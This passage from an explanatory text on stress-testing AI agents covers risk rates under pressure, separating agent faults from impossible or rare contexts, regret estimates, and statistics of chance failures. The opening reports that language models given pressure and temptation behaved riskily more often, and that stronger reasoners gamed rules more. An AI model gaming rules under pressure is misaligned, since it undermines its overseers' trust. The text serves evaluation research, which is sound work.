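*AutoControl Arena* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in 70 scenarios covering seven categories of risk, varying the stress and temptation the agent faced instead of the difficulty of its task. The framework generates test environments automatically, using program code to keep track of the facts and language models to generate the less predictable parts.

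The risk rate rose from 21.7% to 54.5% under pressure, with larger increases for more capable models. Better reasoning made models safer in scenarios about direct harm but less safe in those about gaming the rules. Pressure is therefore worth including as a setting in a stress test, though its effect on one model does not reliably predict its effect on another.

Li and colleagues chose the stress and temptation settings by hand, so the experiment does not show that a learned sampler would have found them or their most dangerous combinations. The 54.5% rate is also not an estimate of risk in real use. If 5% of real situations resembled the pressured scenarios and the rest resembled the other scenarios, the overall rate would be about 23%.

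## Whether a failing context shows a fault in the agent

A search for failures will also find some that are not the agent's fault. The task may be impossible in a given context, the context may never occur in use, or the agent may have been unlucky. Retraining on such failures wastes effort, and a count of failures doesn't show how many of them matter.

### Impossible contexts

If a parked lorry blocks the only street to a customer, the delivery robot will fail, but so would any other robot. A sampler that can place lorries freely will soon learn to block streets. Similarly, in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), a program trained to build mazes that minimised an agent's return put the goal where the agent couldn't reach it.

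One way to check whether the agent is at fault is to have a planner attempt the same task. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool that does this. AIProbe chooses contexts by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each setting into equal intervals and uses every interval equally often. With ten friction levels and ten speeds, ten samples would include each friction level and each speed once. This spreads the tests evenly over each setting but not over combinations of settings. If a car failed at one borderline speed for each friction level, with no speed repeated, ten such samples would miss all ten failing combinations 37% of the time, about as often as independent draws would.

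AIProbe then searches for a sequence of actions that completes the task safely. The search chooses from the same actions as the agent and simulates their effects, but it doesn't use the agent's policy. Mehta and colleagues classify the agent's failure as an agent error if the search succeeds, and as an environment error if no solution exists.

They tested agents in five domains, with 10,000 contexts in each repetition. The table gives averages over ten repetitions.

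| Domain | Solvable | Unsolvable | Agent's failures in solvable contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 9,975 | 25 | 263 |
| Cooperative navigation (three agents share out three landmarks) | 9,939 | 48 | 98 |
| Flappy Bird (a bird flies between pipes) | 1,375 | 933 | 268 |
| Lava (a grid with deadly cells) | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 |
| Bipedal Walker (a two-legged robot) | unknown | unknown | unknown |

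The Lava agent failed in 6,815 contexts, all unsolvable. Lava could cover anywhere from none to all of the grid, so it often cut off the goal. Anyone who looked only at the 68% failure rate would have rejected an agent with no detected faults. When Mehta and colleagues removed the lava from the agent's model, or removed the penalty for entering it, the agent failed in about 2,100 of the solvable contexts.

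The fuzzing method CureFuzz found about 214,000 distinct failures of the original Lava agent, far more than AIProbe. But since that agent passed every solvable context in AIProbe's sample, most of CureFuzz's failures probably came from unsolvable mazes too.

The planner needs a simulator in which the same actions always have the same effects. This rules out Bipedal Walker, where the agent failed in 7,880 contexts for unknown reasons. In Flappy Bird, the search ran out of time on about 7,700 contexts, and its "unsolvable" labels are also uncertain. In a comparison with 30 minutes per context, AIProbe's search labelled 817 contexts unsolvable, while a breadth-first search, which tries shorter action sequences first, labelled only 20 unsolvable and ran out of time on most of the rest. The ACAS Xu results also need caution, because the paper gives the original agent's total failures as 54 in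 one table and 483 in another.

Where a planner is impractical, a tester can run other agents in the failing context, as Kang and colleagues did with a second agent. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) used a group of agents in four simplified Atari games. They used MDPFuzz to find contexts where a single strong agent failed, then counted how many of those contexts at least one agent in the group could pass. The share ranged from 38% in Space Invaders to 89% in Seaquest. Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the remaining contexts are unsolvable, but this check can only prove that a context is solvable. Agents trained in the same way may share a weakness, and discarding every context in which they all fail would hide it.

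Another check compares two versions of the same task. *Gimitest* (2026), a testing tool, looks for cases where an agent passes a hard version but fails an easier one. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, Gimitest found more than 100 starting positions from which the agent failed even though it had succeeded with the pole tilted further. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (2025) applies similar comparisons to robot plans, without needing to know the best plan. If outcomes are random, the tester has to repeat both runs, because an agent that fails 10% of the time in each version will pass the hard one and fail the easy one in 9% of pairs by chance.

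Impossible contexts don't belong in a list of the agent's faults, but an estimate of risk should include them because customers behind a blocked street still don't get their parcels. The agent can also behave wrongly in these contexts, for example if the robot drives into the lorry when it should stop.

### Regret

Even in a solvable context, the agent may already be doing about as well as possible. Regret measures how much better it could have done:

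$$\mathrm{Regret}(c) = V^{*}(c) - V(c)$$

where $V^{*}(c)$ is the highest mean return that any policy can achieve in context $c$. An impossible context has zero regret if every policy gets the same return there.

Suppose the best possible delivery robot would fail on 0.5% of dry trips, 2% of wet trips and 45% of icy trips. The robot under test fails on 1%, 10% and 50%.

| Surface | Failures in 10,000 trips | Avoidable failures |
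|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90 | 45 |
| Wet | 90 | 72 |
| Icy | 50 | 5 |

The agent fails most often on ice, but improving it there would gain the least. An engineer should work on wet pavement first, where regret per trip is also highest. The 50% failure rate is still the relevant number for a customer on an icy hill.

Dennis and colleagues made regret the objective of a training method called PAIRED. One program builds environments, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, attempt them. The builder and the antagonist are both rewarded with the regret, which is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. Both agents fail in an unsolvable maze, so the builder receives no reward for it and learns to build mazes that only the antagonist can solve. On a hand-designed maze called Labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained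 against the worst-case builder. This comparison again measures the benefit of training. Testing a fixed agent would mean keeping the protagonist unchanged and training only the builder and the antagonist.

Nobody knows $V^{*}(c)$ in a realistic problem, so regret is estimated from an antagonist's return. A weak antagonist makes regret look too low, and a solvable context in which both agents fail is counted as harmless. Chance can also make regret look too high. To reduce noise in training, Dennis and colleagues subtracted the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return over several runs. If two identical agents each pass half of the time and get four runs, this method gives an average regret of 0.44, although the true difference is zero. A tester should therefore compare the two agents' average returns.

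Estimates of regret that take less compute use the agent's own predictions of its return. *No Regrets* examined two of these in a robot-navigation simulator and found that they correlated more closely with the agent's success rate than with its regret. The paper also tried scoring levels by the agent's failure rate, which worked well for choosing training levels when all the candidates were solvable but badly when some were not, because unsolvable levels got the highest scores. *TRACED* (2025) takes one of the older estimates and adds a term for errors in predicting the next state. This tightens a theoretical bound on the estimate's error, but the method, too, is for training.

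Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, used regret to test a fixed agent, TiZero, which had trained for 45 days to play simulated football. They compared it with 48 earlier versions of itself and three simple built-in bots, and varied the positions of the players and the ball. If a weaker player scores against TiZero more often than TiZero scores against itself from the same position, TiZero could have done better. The difference is a lower limit on TiZero's regret, apart from sampling error. They found that TiZero missed chances near the opponent's goal, had trouble with the offside rule and scored accidental own goals.

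Some regret is unavoidable. In the Guarded Maze, suppose an agent loses 10 points more on the long path than on the short one, and a guard on the short path takes away 100. An agent that takes the long path has a regret of 10 in every unguarded maze, while one that takes the short path has a regret of 90 in every guarded maze. Because the guard is hidden, no policy avoids both kinds of regret. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows that a regret-seeking builder can end up choosing only contexts where regret cannot be reduced. A planner that knows where the guard is has information the agent lacks, so its solution doesn't prove that the agent made a mistake. It is fairer to compare the agent with a single reference agent that has the same observations, and to measure both over all contexts.

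### Contexts that never occur

The maze sampler with clipped weights drifted to a mean payment of about 450. Payments above 450 occur in about one in 6.4 million nominal mazes. An agent that does badly in such mazes has a real weakness, but hardly anyone will encounter it.

A tester can reject contexts whose likelihood falls below a set limit. For example, capping the payment at 243 excludes the one maze in 10,000 with a higher payment. The right limit depends on how much the agent will be used. An operator who runs a million episodes a year would still encounter about 100 payments above this cap, so the test report has to give the probability of the excluded contexts.

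When a context has several settings, the tester should limit how unlikely each setting can be, as well as the whole context, because one extreme setting may barely affect how the context ranks by overall probability density. Suppose 20 independent settings each follow a Gaussian distribution, and a context has one setting five standard deviations from its mean and the rest at typical distances from theirs. About 0.15% of nominal draws have a lower density, so a limit that excludes only the least likely 0.1% would accept this context. Yet a given setting is that far from its mean in fewer than one draw in a million.

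Neither limit helps if the nominal distribution is unrealistic. If it draws temperature and snowfall independently, it will produce snow at 30 °C, even though each value may be common on its own. Rules about which settings can occur together can exclude such contexts, much as Q-DEG repairs scenes that don't match the robot's instruction.

Simulator errors cause a similar problem. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) studies artificial websites used to train agents and notes that a rare defect can make a task impossible for any policy. In experiments that trained agents on working websites with defects put back in, the most frequent defects were not the most harmful.

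A sampler that seeks failures also makes rare simulator bugs common in its draws. Suppose that, in 1,000 nominal episodes, an agent fails once through its own mistake and once because of a simulator bug. If the sampler matches the failure distribution, the bug will cause half of the failures it draws, and the weighted failure rate will be twice the agent's true rate. Importance weights can't correct this, because the bug does cause one failure per 1,000 nominal episodes in the simulator. The tester needs other evidence to separate the two, and can get it by watching recordings of each kind of failure and repeating a few in a second simulator or on the real system. If a physical failure disappears when the simulator uses smaller time steps, it was probably caused by a numerical error.

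### Failures by chance

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of failing in each of 100 contexts, and a tester runs it ten times in each. A particular context shows four or more failures with probability 1.28%. The chance that at least one of the 100 does so is

$$1 - (1-0.0128)^{100} \approx 72\%$$

The tester will therefore probably find a context with an apparent failure rate of at least 40%, even though all the contexts are equally hard. Searching more contexts makes higher apparent rates more likely. With 10,000 contexts, there is a 77% chance that the agent fails at least six of ten runs in one or more of them.

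As with levels ranked by success rate, the runs used to select a context can't also confirm that its failure rate is high. An ordinary context with a 10% failure rate has a 1.3% chance of producing four or more failures in ten fresh runs. At a 40% failure rate, the chance is 62%, so ten runs would often miss a real problem. Thirty fresh runs separate the two cases much better. The chance of seven or more failures is then 2.6% at the 10% rate and 98% at the 40% rate.

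The same bias affects Samvelyan and colleagues' football tests. They estimated regret from four repetitions and stored the highest estimate for each combination of 160 ball positions and 51 reference players. Some of these 8,160 estimates are almost certainly too high, so a tester should replay the worst cases before treating them as faults.

Fresh runs can confirm that the agent often fails in one particular context. Confirming a general rule, such as "the agent fails on tasks with long instructions", requires fresh tasks, because the tester may have tried many descriptions of the original tasks before finding one that fit the failures.

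### Selection-aware stress testing

*Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a procedure for testing such rules. It compares three workflows, or ways of organising a language model's work. The baseline, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and using tools. Plan + Verifier adds a plan and a check by the model, and Confirmation Gate asks for approval before irreversible actions.

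The procedure divides the tasks into a discovery half and a confirmation half. On the discovery half, it selects the better of the two enhanced workflows, then searches for a rule that gives more weight to tasks where an enhanced workflow's advantage is smallest. The rule can use only features known before the run, such as the length of the goal or the tools required. Limits on the weights stop a few tasks from dominating. The procedure then applies the rule unchanged to the confirmation half.

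The procedure also repeats the search on resampled discovery tasks. If this produces very different rules, the original rule is too unstable to reuse. Xu and colleagues required a stability score of at least 0.60.

They used 80 τ-bench tasks, 40 in each half, and ran every workflow twice per task, which made 480 episodes for each of two models.

| Result | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow selected on discovery tasks | Plan + Verifier | Confirmation Gate |
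| Advantage over ReAct on confirmation tasks | 0.0 points | 2.5 points |
| Highest stability of any stress rule | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Planned claims confirmed | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

With Qwen3-8B, Plan + Verifier did 3.75 points better than ReAct on the discovery tasks, or three more successes in 80 episodes, but this advantage disappeared on the confirmation tasks. The 2.5-point advantage with Qwen2.5-7B is two episodes, well within the range of chance. One stress rule for Qwen3-8B was meant to find tasks where Plan + Verifier did badly, but on the confirmation tasks it picked out, Plan + Verifier was 13 points ahead, with a standard error of 14.

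These results don't show that the workflows are equally good. With 40 confirmation tasks and an effective sample size of 20, the procedure had only about a 4% chance of detecting a true ten-point disadvantage. With 200 tasks and an effective sample size of 100, the chance rose to 40%. In a separate simulation with 200 confirmation tasks, the procedure found and confirmed a planted weakness 65% of the time.

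The models were also weak, with overall success rates between 11% and 21%. With Qwen3-8B, all three workflows failed in 104 of the 160 combinations of task and repetition, which left little difference between the workflows to measure. Some of those tasks may have been impossible or may have had incorrect expected answers. Both models attempted the same 80 tasks, so the second experiment is not an independent check of the benchmark.

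### What a test report should state

Xu and colleagues report every claim they planned to test, including those they could not confirm. Readers can't judge one striking failure without knowing how many searches it took to find it. A report on a learned sampler should be just as open about the sampler. The table gives a hypothetical example for an agent that takes the short path in the maze, where a payment above 44.4 counts as a failure.

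| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Nominal distribution | Guard with probability 0.2, exponential payment with mean 32, both from the benchmark's definition |
| Sampler | After the first batch, 80% of draws with a guard always present and a fitted mean payment, which was 76.4 in the final batch; 20% nominal |
| Budget | Three batches of 400 episodes, the first entirely nominal, plus 60 fresh runs |
| Estimated failure rate | 5%, with a standard error of 0.4 points, from the last batch with unclipped mixture weights |
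| Fresh runs | 20 failing contexts, three new runs each, all failures |
| Failures set aside | None; the long path avoids the payment in every maze |
| Unsampled regions | Unguarded mazes appeared only among the 560 nominal draws |

The reported budget should include the runs used to fit the sampler, since counting only the final batch can make the sampler look efficient when it isn't. If the tester excludes failures as impossible or unrealistic, the report should give the number excluded and the check used, so that readers can dispute the exclusions.

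For the last row, if none of the 560 nominal episodes failed without a guard, the tester can be 95% confident that such failures occur in fewer than 0.54% of mazes.
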